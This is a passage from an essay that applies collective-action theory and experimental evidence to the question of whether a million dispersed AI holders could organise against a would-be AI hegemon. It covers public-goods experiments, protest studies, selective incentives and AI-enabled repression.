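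Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, reported 87 experiments on 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Most players earned course credit instead of cash and had several days for each of ten decisions. When players got back 30 cents of each dollar they contributed, groups of 40 and 100 gave more on average than groups of 4 and 10. When they got back 75 cents, group size made no clear difference. But when the researchers cut the return to 3 cents in groups of 40, contributions dropped substantially over the ten rounds. The higher returns are less realistic for a large group, since one of a million holders would get back far less than 30 cents of each dollar they spent on resistance.

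Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, tested large groups with low returns more thoroughly. They linked four German laboratories over the internet, and 5,160 people took part across all their experiments. Players had €1.20 to divide in each of ten rounds and saw the group's average contribution after each round. The table shows the share of their money that players put in the pot, averaged over eight groups of each kind.

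| Group size | Return per euro | First round | Last round | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 cents | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | 2 cents | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 60 | 4 cents | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | 2 cents | 32% | 4% | 13% |
| 100 | 4 cents | 39% | 8% | 23% |

On this evidence, quite a few people contribute to a large group's effort even when their own share makes little difference. Olson wrote that a man who did so, like one trying to hold back a flood with a pail, would seem "more of a crank than a saint". Players in the groups of 100 gave around a third of their money at the start, though they personally got back only 2 to 4 cents for each euro they gave. These groups gave slightly more than the groups of 60. Weimann and colleagues conclude that Olson's prediction for large groups fails.

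That conclusion is a little strong. The groups of 100 matched the groups of eight only when the return was 4 cents, and at 2 cents they gave half as much. By the last round every large group was giving less than a tenth of its money. Giving also declines in small groups in this game, so the decline doesn't show that size caused it, but it does suggest that first-round giving is a poor guide to a struggle that lasts for years. Isaac and colleagues found a slower decline when players knew that the game would be longer, but even in their single 60-round experiment contributions fell from 51% to 19%.

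The largest groups so far had about a thousand members. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019) had Spanish volunteers play online for two weeks, making one decision a day. It compared a group of 100, where the return was 10 cents per unit given, with a group of 1,000, where it was 1 cent. Average contributions in the two groups were indistinguishable. Contributions declined in both, but more slowly than is usual in small laboratory groups. The study's main weakness is that it had only one group of each size, so chance differences between the two could have hidden an effect.

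### From a thousand players to a million holders

To extend these results to a million people, we need to know which feature of the game affects players' decisions. Weimann and colleagues think it is how obvious the advantage of cooperation is, which they measure as the return minus 1/*N*, the return at which a contribution would bring the group no net gain. Another measure, from Davis and Holt, is the smallest share of members who must contribute for the contributors to break even. In a group of 100 with a return of 4 cents, that share is 25%, since it takes 25 contributors to break even.

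These measures give opposite answers for the million holders with a $10 million defence worth $1 billion. A holder who gives a dollar gets back a hundredth of a cent. Subtracting 1/*N* leaves about 0.0001, far below the 0.003 of Weimann and colleagues' least promising groups, which suggests very low contributions. But if 10,000 holders, or 1% of the group, contributed, they would break even. None of Weimann and colleagues' groups had a break-even share below 20%, so on this measure the million holders should find cooperation easier than any of those groups did.

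Weimann and colleagues' measure fitted their data better than the break-even share did in most of their statistical tests. The experiment with a thousand players supports the break-even share instead, although the paper reporting it doesn't draw this conclusion. Players gave the same in both groups, and the break-even share was 10% in both, while Weimann and colleagues' measure was ten times lower in the larger group. Neither set of experiments involved anywhere near a million people, so it would be unwise to rely on either.

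Other experiments confirm that the effect of size depends on what grows with the group. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) compared groups of 4 and 40 in two games. People in the larger group gave more in a public goods game with a fixed return, but cooperated less in a many-person prisoner's dilemma. The published version, *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, attributes the difference to what everyone gains if all cooperate. That gain rises with each new member in the first game, but in the second it stays the same and more people have to cooperate to reach it.

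Real collective goods often have a limit. A hospital that needs 50 litres of blood gets no benefit from the next litre. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, found that medium-sized groups cooperated most in a game with such a limit. Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, did not reproduce this pattern. They had the same people play in groups of 5 to 40, and cooperation was slightly higher in the larger groups. About half of the players never cooperated at any size. The largest groups played first and the smallest last, over several months, so fading enthusiasm might explain the small effect.

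Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarcer. In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia in mainland China, which sharply shrank the community around the Chinese-language edition. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, studied contributors outside the mainland who could still edit it. These contributors cut their contributions by about 43% on average, although Olson's theory would suggest that they had more reason to contribute, since fewer others were left to do the work. Zhang and Zhu's explanation is that people enjoy contributing more when more people benefit. That might help an open movement against a would-be hegemon, but it would be less help to someone who has to leak documents in secret.

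### What small stakes can and can't show

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that large groups fail simply because each person's contribution is too small to matter. If that were the reason, the groups of 100 and 1,000 should have given nothing from the start. But they did give something, so a million AI holders might too.

But generosity cost the players very little. In Weimann and colleagues' experiments, a player had €12 in total to give away, and average earnings in the first set were about €15 for an hour and a half. Players in the thousand-person game earned about €10 over two weeks, half of it for taking part. An AI holder who refuses to deal with a would-be hegemon may lose a business, and a whistleblower may go to prison. People who give up 40 cents to be decent to strangers might not accept losses that large.

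Players also had no opponent trying to outspend them, punish the generous ones or mislead them about the return. And the experimenters had already done much of the work that makes large groups hard to organise by finding the members, explaining the problem and guaranteeing that contributions would produce a return. Players therefore faced almost none of the fixed costs in Pecorino and Temimi's model.

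The course-credit experiments are a partial exception, because students had to log on for each decision, and the software recorded a contribution of zero for anyone who didn't. In the second half of the game, between 35% and 45% of the students in groups of 100 didn't enter a decision. Some may have meant to give nothing, but others probably didn't bother, even with up to three points on their final grade at stake.

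Small stakes could also mislead in the opposite direction. A student who keeps the whole €1.20 loses only a few cents, but the same student might take real risks to avoid living under a dictator. We can't learn how many would from experiments with such small sums.

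## Is resistance to a hegemon something people would free-ride on?

Players in the laboratory games risked only a few euros. In *The paradox of revolution*, the economist Gordon Tullock (1971) extended Olson's argument to people who might lose their liberty or their lives. He asked why anyone would join an uprising against a government when a successful one would also free people who took no part. Anyone considering whether to resist a would-be AI hegemon faces much the same choice.

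### Tullock's calculation

Suppose freedom from the hegemon is worth *B* to one person, and resistance will succeed with probability *q* if that person does not join. Joining raises the probability by *d*. Someone who joins gets a private reward *R* if resistance succeeds, such as a job in the new government, and a punishment *P* if it fails. They have a probability *w* of suffering an injury *I* while resisting. They also get some satisfaction *E* from taking part, which Tullock called entertainment.

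Staying at home is worth *qB*. In a slightly simplified version of Tullock's formula, joining adds

*dB* + (*q* + *d*)*R* − (1 − *q* − *d*)*P* − *wI* + *E*

In a large population *d* is close to zero, which leaves roughly

*qR* − (1 − *q*)*P* − *wI* + *E*

People who stay at home enjoy the same freedom as people who join, so the choice to join depends only on the private consequences, not on the value of freedom, *B*.

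For example, suppose freedom is worth $10,000 to someone whose help raises the chance of success by one in a million. Helping gains them one cent on average. If helping also carries a 1% risk of losing $50,000, it costs them $500 on average. Freedom would have to be worth $500 million to them to justify the risk by itself.

Tullock concluded that private rewards and punishments explain who takes part in an uprising far better than the quality of the government does. Apolte (2016), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship*, criticizes parts of the theory but agrees that nobody can consistently infer an uprising's chance of success from how deprived the population is.

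The formula also implies that people should favour the side they expect to win, since a higher *q* makes the reward more likely and the punishment less likely. News that many others will resist should then lead more people to join them. Free riding suggests the opposite, because someone who hears this news may decide that their own help isn't needed.

### How individual efforts combine

One in a million is an assumption, and whether it is reasonable depends on how people's efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that efforts add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the result can depend on the smallest or the largest contribution. A fourth possibility is a threshold, where nothing happens until enough people contribute. Hirshleifer didn't write about AI, so the examples below are only illustrations.

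| What decides the result | An act of resistance using AI | Effect of one holder's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of all efforts | Holders lend computing time to search company records for a would-be hegemon's hidden acquisitions | Each hour helps a little |
| The best single effort | One holder's AI finds a secret backdoor in the would-be hegemon's software, and the holder publishes the proof | The first proof achieves everything, and later ones add nothing |
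| The weakest effort | Members of a coalition use AI to guard shared plans, which an intruder can steal from any one of them | One careless member undoes everyone's work |
| A threshold | Customers' AI agents arrange a boycott that will bankrupt the would-be hegemon if 300 of its 1,000 customers leave | It matters only if exactly 299 others leave |

Searching company records poses the ordinary free-rider problem. Free riding is even more tempting with the backdoor, because a holder has no reason to search if another holder will publish. But the group needs only one volunteer, and larger groups are more likely to include one, as Oliver and Marwell argued.

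Members can hardly free-ride on protecting the shared plans, because a member who slacks off exposes its own secrets too. But they do have to trust each other. If I expect somebody else to be careless, my own care is wasted, so a group can get stuck at a low standard as easily as it can settle on a high one. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function*, find several such equilibria even when the members are initially alike, and the best of them is still inefficient. Larger groups are also more likely to leak simply because they have more members who could lapse. If each member has a 0.1% chance of a lapse, ten members keep the secret 99% of the time, but a thousand keep it only 37% of the time.

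Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, with players who moved one after another. As predicted, players free-rode least when the weakest effort decided the result and most when the strongest effort did.

In the boycott, a customer's choice depends on what the others seem likely to do. If each of the other 999 has an independent 30% chance of leaving, one customer has just under a 3% chance of being pivotal. If the others each have a 20% or a 40% chance of leaving, the chance of being pivotal falls below one in a billion. News that more customers are likely to leave can therefore encourage a customer who thought the boycott would fall short, and discourage one who thought it would only just succeed.

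### Do people stay at home when others march?

For years, democrats in Hong Kong marched every 1 July to oppose the Chinese Communist Party's control over the city. Turnout mattered, as in 2003, when about half a million people marched and the government withdrew a security bill.

*Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on the 2016 march with 1,234 students at one university. A week before the march, the students said whether they planned to go and guessed what percentage of the others did, with a bonus for accuracy. In fact, 17% planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure. Two weeks after the march, they asked all the students whether they had gone. The head counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

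| | Students who had guessed below 17% | Students who had guessed above 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the true figure on their forecast of student turnout | Up 4.5 percentage points | Down 9.5 percentage points |
| Marched without learning the figure | 3.5% (10 of 288) | 0.9% (1 of 113) |
| Marched after learning the figure | 1.4% (8 of 585) | 7.3% (18 of 248) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more of the others planned to go than they had guessed, and more likely when they learned that fewer did, as free riding predicts. On average, expecting turnout to be one percentage point higher cut a student's own chance of marching by about half a point. But only 37 students marched, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the drop among those who had guessed too low is only weakly significant.

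The result also has possible explanations other than free riding. The students thought that a bigger march was more likely to succeed, but also more likely to provoke a crackdown. Some may have wanted to show radical friends that they were committed, which is easier in a small crowd. Cantoni and colleagues expect the result mainly in long-running movements under governments that tolerate some protest. In a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or be crushed, people may be more willing to join when others do.

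Resistance to a would-be hegemon could fall into either category. While courts and elections still worked, it would more closely resemble the Hong Kong marches, and people might each leave it to others for years. A last attempt to block a seizure of power would more closely resemble the single uprising.

An experiment in Germany found both reactions at the same events. Before marches by the far-right party Alternative for Germany in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, researchers used Facebook adverts to recruit 1,464 potential marchers and counter-protesters. Each person saw a randomly chosen high or low expert forecast of turnout for both sides. Right-wing supporters were 6 percentage points less likely to say they would go if they saw a high forecast for their own side, while left-wing counter-protesters were 6 points more likely to. The left-wing group knew more fellow protesters, had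 more fun at protests and had more public approval, any of which could explain the difference. The results mostly measure intentions, since few people sent in a photo of themselves at the Berlin protests and nobody did in Erfurt.

Forecasts of the opposing side's turnout had no measurable effect on anyone. This result fits poorly with models like Esteban and Ray's, in which each side's effort depends on the other's. If people resisting a would-be hegemon behave the same way, they may not try harder when it does.

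### Friends and strangers

The Hong Kong students had learned about a whole university, but people seem to react differently to those they know. González (2020), in *Collective action in networks*, studied about 500,000 Chilean high-school students on 16 June 2011, when a national protest for education reform led many to skip school. He compared each student with their past and present classmates, about 80 people on average. Because friends influence each other and often have similar views, he used a less direct source of variation, the number of the classmates' own contacts at other schools who had skipped an earlier protest day.

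Students were more likely to skip school when their classmates did, but only once about half of the classmates were skipping. In González's estimates, going from no classmates skipping to all of them skipping raised a student's own chance of skipping by 4 to 20 percentage points. The effect was stronger in smaller networks. Skipping school isn't the same as protesting, though, and he calculates that only about 22% of the extra absentees in Santiago reached the main rally. Skipping was still a sacrifice, because those who skipped that day went on to miss more school and their risk of having to repeat the year rose by about a third.

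Protesting together can also create friendships that keep people protesting. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) offered a random group of Hong Kong students HK$350 (about US$45) to help estimate the size of the 2017 march while attending it. Among the 849 students with complete data, the offer raised turnout by about 10 percentage points. A year later, with no payment, turnout in the same group was still about 5 points higher than among the other students.

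Their political views hardly differed from the other students' by then. The lasting effect appeared mainly where at least half of the participants in a student's subject and year had received the offer, and students in those groups also reported more new political friends. Bursztyn and colleagues can't tell whether these friends made marching more enjoyable, helped with the arrangements or applied pressure.

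Evidence from Venezuela fits the peer-pressure explanation. Eubank and Kronick (2021), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Free Ride*, used data on nearly all the country's mobile-phone subscribers and found that people whose behaviour was easier for their peers to observe were much more likely to protest. But people don't form friendships at random, so those who were easier to observe may also differ in other ways that affect whether they protest.

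These studies suggest that people may free-ride on strangers but follow their friends. None of them involved AI, but they give a reason to be careful with an app that tells every AI holder how many others have pledged to resist. People who see a large total could decide that they can safely stay at home. Telling them that five close colleagues are going might work better.

### Duty, anger and identity

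An obvious reply to Tullock is that people don't decide whether to resist tyranny by weighing financial gains and losses. His formula can include other motives in *E*, the satisfaction of taking part, but "entertainment", his term for it, describes duty and anger poorly. And if *E* can stand for any motive, a large enough *E* could explain anything, so the formula no longer predicts much.

Concern for others can make the value of freedom matter again in the decision to join. If a million people would each gain $10,000 from success, then a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of success is worth $10,000 to them in total, twenty times the average cost of joining, which is $500. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at more than about five cents of their own money should therefore join, even though their own expected gain is one cent.

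Evidence from the Hong Kong students gives this some support. Those who scored higher on altruism and reciprocity were more likely to march, even after Cantoni and colleagues controlled for political views. The researchers also asked 59 people why they had joined the 2017 march. The most common answer, given by 28, was that they believed it would produce political change, and 27 said that being politically active was an important part of their identity. The first answer is hard to reconcile with Tullock's argument, unless people greatly overestimate their influence or prefer to give a noble reason. But the survey covered only marchers, and most students in the earlier experiment had stayed at home.

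Such motives are most likely to lead people to resist when doing so takes little risk or effort. Apolte mainly criticizes Tullock for overlooking unintended revolutions, which can grow out of such actions. Few people will risk prison over a mild grudge, but it may be enough to make them join a crowd that has already filled the square.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model shows how quickly protest can spread. Suppose that in a group of a hundred, one person will protest whatever happens, another will join once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. All hundred end up protesting. But if the second person is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, only the first person protests, even though the group is almost as angry as before.

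Kuran (1989) uses a related idea to explain why revolutions so often surprise even their leaders. People hide their opposition while it is dangerous, so nobody can tell how close a population is to an uprising. Opinion polls about AI companies could therefore overstate or understate how much people would resist. A would-be hegemon might crush a movement that looks strong, for instance by using AI surveillance to make joining dangerous, or be overwhelmed by one that nobody had noticed.

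### Resistance that pays for itself

Some acts of resistance benefit the person who performs them. Suppose a small firm can spend $200 securing its systems, which cuts from 5% to 1% the chance that a would-be hegemon steals $10,000 worth of its data. This prevents $400 of losses on average, so the firm should pay for it even if nobody else does. If a million firms do the same, the would-be hegemon has far fewer places to steal from, without the firms having to organise.

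This is probably the most dependable kind of resistance, but it has limits. An intruder may move on to a firm with weaker defences, in which case the spending only shifts the harm. A secure office network also doesn't stop anyone from taking over an army or a parliament. Private benefits can also lead people to help the would-be hegemon. The same firm might gain more by becoming its preferred supplier, and Tullock's reasoning applies to people who help the powerful as well as to rebels.

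### The 3.5% rule

The historical record seems somewhat encouraging. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on campaigns that tried to replace governments, and nonviolent campaigns in which more than 3.5% of the population took part had succeeded. If that holds for a would-be hegemon, resistance might still win even if 96.5% of people free-ride. In the United States, 3.5% is about 12 million people. Chenoweth's team estimated that 2 to 4.8 million people, or roughly 0.6–1.4% of the population, joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on 14 June 2025 (Harvard Kennedy School, 2025).

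Chenoweth (2024) later qualified the rule in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calling it a tendency rather than a law because a movement in Bahrain failed decisively in 2011–14 even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful mass nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, so the figure isn't a minimum either.

According to the *3.5% rule* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, Alexei Anisin argues that the dataset omits some failed nonviolent uprisings, and Chenoweth and a colleague have since widened the data and corrected errors. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) asks under what circumstances so many people could protest without violence. If people join when they expect to win, as Tullock's formula implies, a huge crowd may partly be a sign that the government was already failing.

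*Friday on My Mind* distinguishes two ways protests get results. Disruption imposes economic costs on a government, and signalling reveals how many people oppose it. A would-be hegemon that no longer depended on people's labour or support would have less to fear from either.

Even a reliable 3.5% rule wouldn't remove the free-rider problem. Suppose that 35,000 of a million AI holders must join for resistance to succeed, and that each of the others has a 3.5% chance of joining. One holder would then have about a 1 in 460 chance of deciding whether resistance succeeds, so $10,000 worth of freedom would count for about $22 in that holder's decision, far below the $500 cost. If freedom were worth $1 million, it would count for about $2,200, and the holder should join. But if each of the others had only a 3% chance of joining, the holder's chance of deciding the outcome would be practically zero,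 and even $1 million worth of freedom would not justify the risk.

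## What rewards and penalties could bring dispersed holders to take part?

The million AI holders in the earlier example each keep their $10, because it buys them only a tenth of a cent of protection. But if paying also brought a service worth $11, or refusing brought an $11 fine, a holder who cared only about its own gain would pay, whatever the others did. Olson called this a *selective incentive*, a reward given only to those who contribute or a penalty imposed only on those who don't. He argued that every large economic group with a strong lobby in the United States had one.

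### How unions, doctors and farmers found members

A union that wins a pay rise usually wins it for everyone in the factory, so a worker can get the rise without paying dues. Olson argued that American unions became stable only when they began to bargain with employers, who could make union membership a condition of the job. Workers then joined to keep their jobs, and their dues also paid for political campaigns.

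Doctors had gentler reasons to join the American Medical Association. In a Michigan survey that Olson cites, 89% of doctors received its journal. Local medical societies also helped defend members accused of malpractice, and one doctor who lost his membership lost his insurance too. University teachers got their journals from separate learned societies, so they could keep up with their subjects without joining the association that lobbied for them. Olson thought this was probably the main reason they never had as much political power as doctors.

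The American Farm Bureau Federation gives better evidence because its incentives changed over time. It began as a network of local groups whose members had priority access to government-paid farming advisers, and it had 466,000 members in 1921. Officials then limited how much the advisers could do for the organisation. By 1933 membership had dropped to 163,000, even though the Farm Bureau had been winning laws that farmers liked.

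The Illinois branch found a replacement by setting up insurance companies that sold some policies only to members, and supply co-operatives that generally paid dividends only to members. In 1925 it had a tenth fewer members than the branch in neighbouring Iowa, but by 1933 it had twice as many. Other state branches copied the idea, and national membership reached 1,275,000 in 1947.

Farmers were also much poorer in 1933 than in 1947, which could explain part of the national change. Their poverty less easily explains the gap between Illinois and Iowa, since farmers in both states lived through the same slump.

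### Paying for resistance out of a private service

Olson called lobbying of this kind a by-product, because an organisation pays for it with the money or membership it gains by doing something else. An organisation could fund resistance to a would-be hegemon in the same way. Suppose an insurer covers AI holders against cyberattacks. It charges $210 a year for a policy that costs $200 to provide, and it spends the extra $10 on the common defence. With a million customers it raises the full $10 million, even if none of them cares about the defence.

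But a rival can sell the insurance without the defence. If it charges $202, a customer who switches saves $8 and gives up protection worth a tenth of a cent. Every customer has the same reason to leave, so the defence ends up with no funding. The economist George Stigler raised this objection in 1974.

Olson partly anticipated this, conceding that in a perfectly competitive market, an organisation with no special advantage would have nothing left over for lobbying. The Farm Bureau's companies did have advantages, because co-operatives received favourable tax treatment and rural drivers probably had fewer accidents. The insurer in the example would need an advantage worth at least $10 a policy over its cheapest rival. Some customers might pay the extra because they support the cause, but that would be a voluntary contribution, and the insurer couldn't count on a million people making one.

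A by-product organisation can also drift from what its members want. Olson noticed that the Farm Bureau seemed to grow fastest when polls and elections suggested its policies were least popular, and farmers who needed the insurance stayed anyway.

### When to reward and when to punish

A $100 reward for joining and a $100 fine for staying out give a self-interested member the same incentive to join, but they can cost the organiser very different amounts, as Oliver showed in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980). If *k* members out of *n* take part and the incentive costs the organiser *M* per person, rewards cost *Mk* because they go to everyone who takes part, while penalties cost *M*(*n* − *k*) because they fall on everyone else. The table shows these costs for a thousand AI holders at $100 per person.

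| Holders who take part | Cost of rewarding them | Cost of penalising the others |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $5,000 | $95,000 |
| 500 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 950 | $95,000 | $5,000 |

Rewards therefore suit jobs that need only a few people, such as lobbying or publishing a newsletter, while penalties suit jobs that need nearly everyone, such as a strike. Oliver expected organising about half of a group to be hardest, because either method would then have to be applied to many people. For AI holders, this suggests paying the few experts who can search a would-be hegemon's software for backdoors, and penalising the few who break a boycott that everyone else has joined.

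The arithmetic also makes penalties most expensive when hardly anyone has joined a movement, so a new organisation may have to attract its early members with rewards, even if it later relies on penalties.

Some rewards are exceptions to the formula because they cost the same however many people receive them. Famous folk singers drew crowds to protests against the Vietnam War, and a larger crowd didn't make the concert more expensive. Software could work the same way for AI holders. But Oliver thought most rewards of this kind were worth too little to persuade people to do much. When each reward costs money, organisers prefer to reward a few large contributors, and a mass movement can turn into a small professional one.

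Penalties can break up the alliance they are meant to hold together. People who are punished may resent their punishers and retaliate, and groups often expel them permanently. An AI holder expelled from a boycott could then sign a contract with the would-be hegemon.

Even so, penalties may help when a strong opponent can tempt individual members away. Oliver tested this with a game in which weak players could either compete to become a strong player's ally or all unite against it. On her *Research* page, she reports that the weak players united 20% of the time without penalties and 62% with them. The game is a good model of holders who might each prefer a private deal with a would-be hegemon, although a laboratory group is far easier to unite than a million holders.

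### Who pays for the incentive?

Somebody has to buy the rewards or impose the penalties, and everyone who values the collective good benefits when they do. People can therefore free ride on whoever provides the incentives, too.

Rewarding others for contributing can benefit a member even when contributing directly would not. Suppose a firm holds a thousandth of the total stake in a group of a million holders. Each $10 spent on the defence is worth $1,000 to the whole group and so $1 to the firm. The firm would lose $9 by giving $10 itself. But if it can persuade another holder to give $10 by spending 50 cents on a public thank-you, it gains 50 cents overall. The resulting $10 would be worth only a tenth of a cent to an ordinary holder, who would therefore leave the thank-you to someone else.

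Oliver describes how groups sometimes solve this problem by adding another layer of incentives. Charity campaigns give business leaders lunches and thank them in newspaper advertisements. The leaders use their control over promotions and working conditions to get employees to donate. Someone has to provide the incentives at each layer, but the people at the top may be few enough to organise by themselves.

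Several of Olson's critics replied that a political entrepreneur could organise a group in return for money, votes or status. In an appendix added to his book in 1971, Olson accepted that such a leader could help a small group strike a bargain. He argued that the leader of a large group would still need rewards or penalties, because no member has a reason to pay the leader voluntarily either.

Elected politicians are a partial exception. The economist Richard Wagner pointed out that they may serve even a completely unorganised group to win its votes. A candidate could promise to block a would-be hegemon and, after winning, pay for it out of taxes, but only while elections still decide who governs.

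Social approval is another possible reward, since thanking people costs almost nothing. But someone has to approach each holder, which takes time, and an honour loses its value if thousands share it. Oliver suggests that a strong ideology can replace some material incentives, because people who believe in a cause need less persuading.

### Four designs for AI holders

The table lists four ways to give AI holders a private reason to help. The data-bargaining body comes from a detailed proposal about AI. The other three are hypothetical, adapted from Olson's and Oliver's cases.

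| Design | What non-members or refusers lose | Main running costs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and insurance pool | Insurance, attack alerts and emergency help | Claims, reserves and security staff | One attack hits every member at once, or a cheaper insurer takes the customers |
| Computing co-operative | Discounted computing power | Chips or cloud contracts, electricity and staff | A large provider offers a better discount |
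| Data-bargaining body | A share of licence fees | Negotiators, lawyers and systems for tracking data | AI companies buy similar data elsewhere |
| Legal duty to contribute | A fine or a licence | Inspectors and courts | Too many holders refuse, or the would-be hegemon controls the government |

The security pool might have the advantage over rivals that a by-product organisation needs. If members share records of attacks on their systems, a large pool can spot new attacks sooner than a small one, and a cheaper insurer with fewer customers couldn't match its alerts. But withholding alerts from non-members could endanger members, because an intruder who takes over a non-member's computers can use them to attack the pool's members. The pool might therefore have to give urgent warnings to everyone, leaving it with less to offer those who pay. It would also need large reserves or outside backing,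 because one attack could hit many members at once, and ordinary insurance relies on most customers not claiming at the same time.

A computing co-operative would use its members' combined buying power. If buying in bulk saved 20%, members could take a 15% discount and leave the other 5% to pay for audits of suspect AI systems. A cloud company that buys far more chips could offer 16% and draw the co-operative's members away. If the would-be hegemon owned that company, it would have a good reason to sell at a loss for a while.

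In Illinois, the Farm Bureau's political organisation held all the voting shares in its businesses, so customers couldn't vote to stop funding the lobbying. The same arrangement could be risky here, because a computing co-operative could keep its customers even if its leaders made a private deal with the would-be hegemon.

**The data-bargaining body** is the most developed of the four. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and others pool their data and have representatives they trust negotiate with AI companies over payment, how the data may be used and what the companies must report. It proposes this because information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero and most of the profit goes to whoever has the money to exploit it on a large scale.

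For the proposal to work, members would also have to stop companies from taking the data without a deal. Governments would have to confirm that joint bargaining doesn't break competition law, which the proposal treats as perhaps the most basic obstacle. Researchers would need better ways to estimate how much a set of data improves a model, so that members could tell a good offer from a bad one.

The licence fees are a selective incentive because the body can pay them to members alone, while any limits it wins on AI companies also protect outsiders. But an AI company could offer higher fees in return for looser limits, and members who joined for the fees might accept. The highest bidder could even be the would-be hegemon. The proposal partly addresses this by letting most users have some of the data freely while making market leaders negotiate for it.

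If the pool demands a high price, a publisher outside it can also sell similar articles for slightly less and win the contract, much as a wheat farmer gains when other farmers cut production. In *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, Prewitt (2025) therefore argues that these bodies need data nobody else has. He also thinks they must sometimes override individual members' wishes, as unions do. Otherwise an AI company could buy out the most valuable members one at a time.

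Prewitt, who co-wrote the bargaining proposal, admits that such bodies have had few major successes, and blames this partly on their unclear legal status. One of his thought experiments avoids the problem of outsiders by putting all the records of a country's public hospitals under a single body. The body would use them to build a leading medical AI, and the country's citizens would share the proceeds. But he doubts that specialised data will be critical to the best general-purpose models. If he is right, a data body might win good terms in medicine or journalism and still have little power over a would-be hegemon whose strength lay in general-purpose models.

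A legal duty could require each holder to pay a levy, keep certain records or report suspicious requests, which would remove the need to attract volunteers. Olson's closest example is the American state bar associations, which many states required every practising lawyer to join.

Whether people obey such a law can depend on how many others do. Suppose a million holders each owe $10, the fine for refusing is $500, and inspectors can catch 1,000 refusers a year. If 10,000 refuse, each has a 10% chance of being fined, an average cost of $50, so paying the levy is cheaper. If 100,000 refuse, the chance falls to 1% and the average cost to $5, so more holders will refuse. Refusing becomes cheaper than paying once more than 50,000 holders, or 5% of the group, refuse. A would-be hegemon that persuaded slightly more than 5% to refuse together could make the law collapse.

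Oliver describes a slower version of this problem. When nearly everyone obeys a rule, enforcing it seems a waste of money, so the authorities relax. More people then break the rule until the authorities have to act again, as has happened with vaccination requirements for schoolchildren. Agreements that AI agents enforce automatically might reduce such lapses. Somebody would still have to get the law passed, and lobbying for it is open to free riding, like any other collective good.

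### A ruler can punish people for joining

A hegemon can use selective incentives too. Tullock's private payoffs included the punishment that rebels suffer if they lose, and AI can make rebels easier to find and punish. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from facial-recognition firms.

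Local police bought more of this technology after unrest. When a prefecture, a large administrative area, had one standard deviation more unrest in a quarter, its purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies.) Because the places that buy the most also have the most unrest, it is hard to tell whether the technology works.

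Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, which police can't control and which affects whether people protest, especially when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. They found that weather favouring unrest had a smaller effect in prefectures whose police already had more facial-recognition AI. One standard deviation more of the technology reduced the effect by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half when police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, although cameras alone made no clear difference.

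Two further tests support the result. AI bought by bodies such as schools and hospitals had no significant effect on unrest, so the explanation is probably not that well-run or technologically advanced places are calmer. Unrest in the previous quarter didn't change the effect of the weather.

The evidence is limited because the amount of AI each police force owned, unlike the weather, was within people's control, and some of the main estimates are only weakly significant. The study also can't separate people who stayed at home because they feared being identified from people whom the police stopped in advance. Only the first group responded to a penalty in Olson's sense. The data end in 2020, so they don't show what police could do with today's far more capable AI.

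Beraja and colleagues also found that repression helped the firms that supplied the technology for it. In the two years after a firm won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Some were for commercial customers. A ruler who spends on control can thus also gain a stronger AI industry, which has a reason to want more such contracts.

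Oliver considered only the incentives that members of a group give one another, but her arithmetic also shows why a ruler has the advantage early on. A ruler punishes people who join the resistance, while a movement punishes people who don't. If 1,000 of a million holders resist, the ruler has 1,000 people to punish and the movement has 999,000. Once 900,000 resist, the ruler has 900,000 to punish and the movement has 100,000. AI could weaken the protection that resisters get from large numbers, because a provider that controls people's accounts might be able to suspend 900,000 of them with little more effort than 1,000.

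Better identification of participants can also make their expected losses larger than any reward the movement could offer. If facial recognition raised a participant's risk of losing $50,000 from 1% to 5%, the expected loss would rise from $500 to $2,500, and no insurance discount is likely to make up for that.

Selective incentives may help the ruler find its opponents, because an organisation can't reward contributors without knowing who they are. A ruler who obtained a resistance fund's donor list could punish everyone on it. A by-product organisation gives its members some cover, since a customer of the security pool can plausibly claim to have wanted only the insurance. But the pool would be easy to find, and the ruler could close it down without knowing which members supported the resistance.

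## Are some AI holders large enough to act without the rest?

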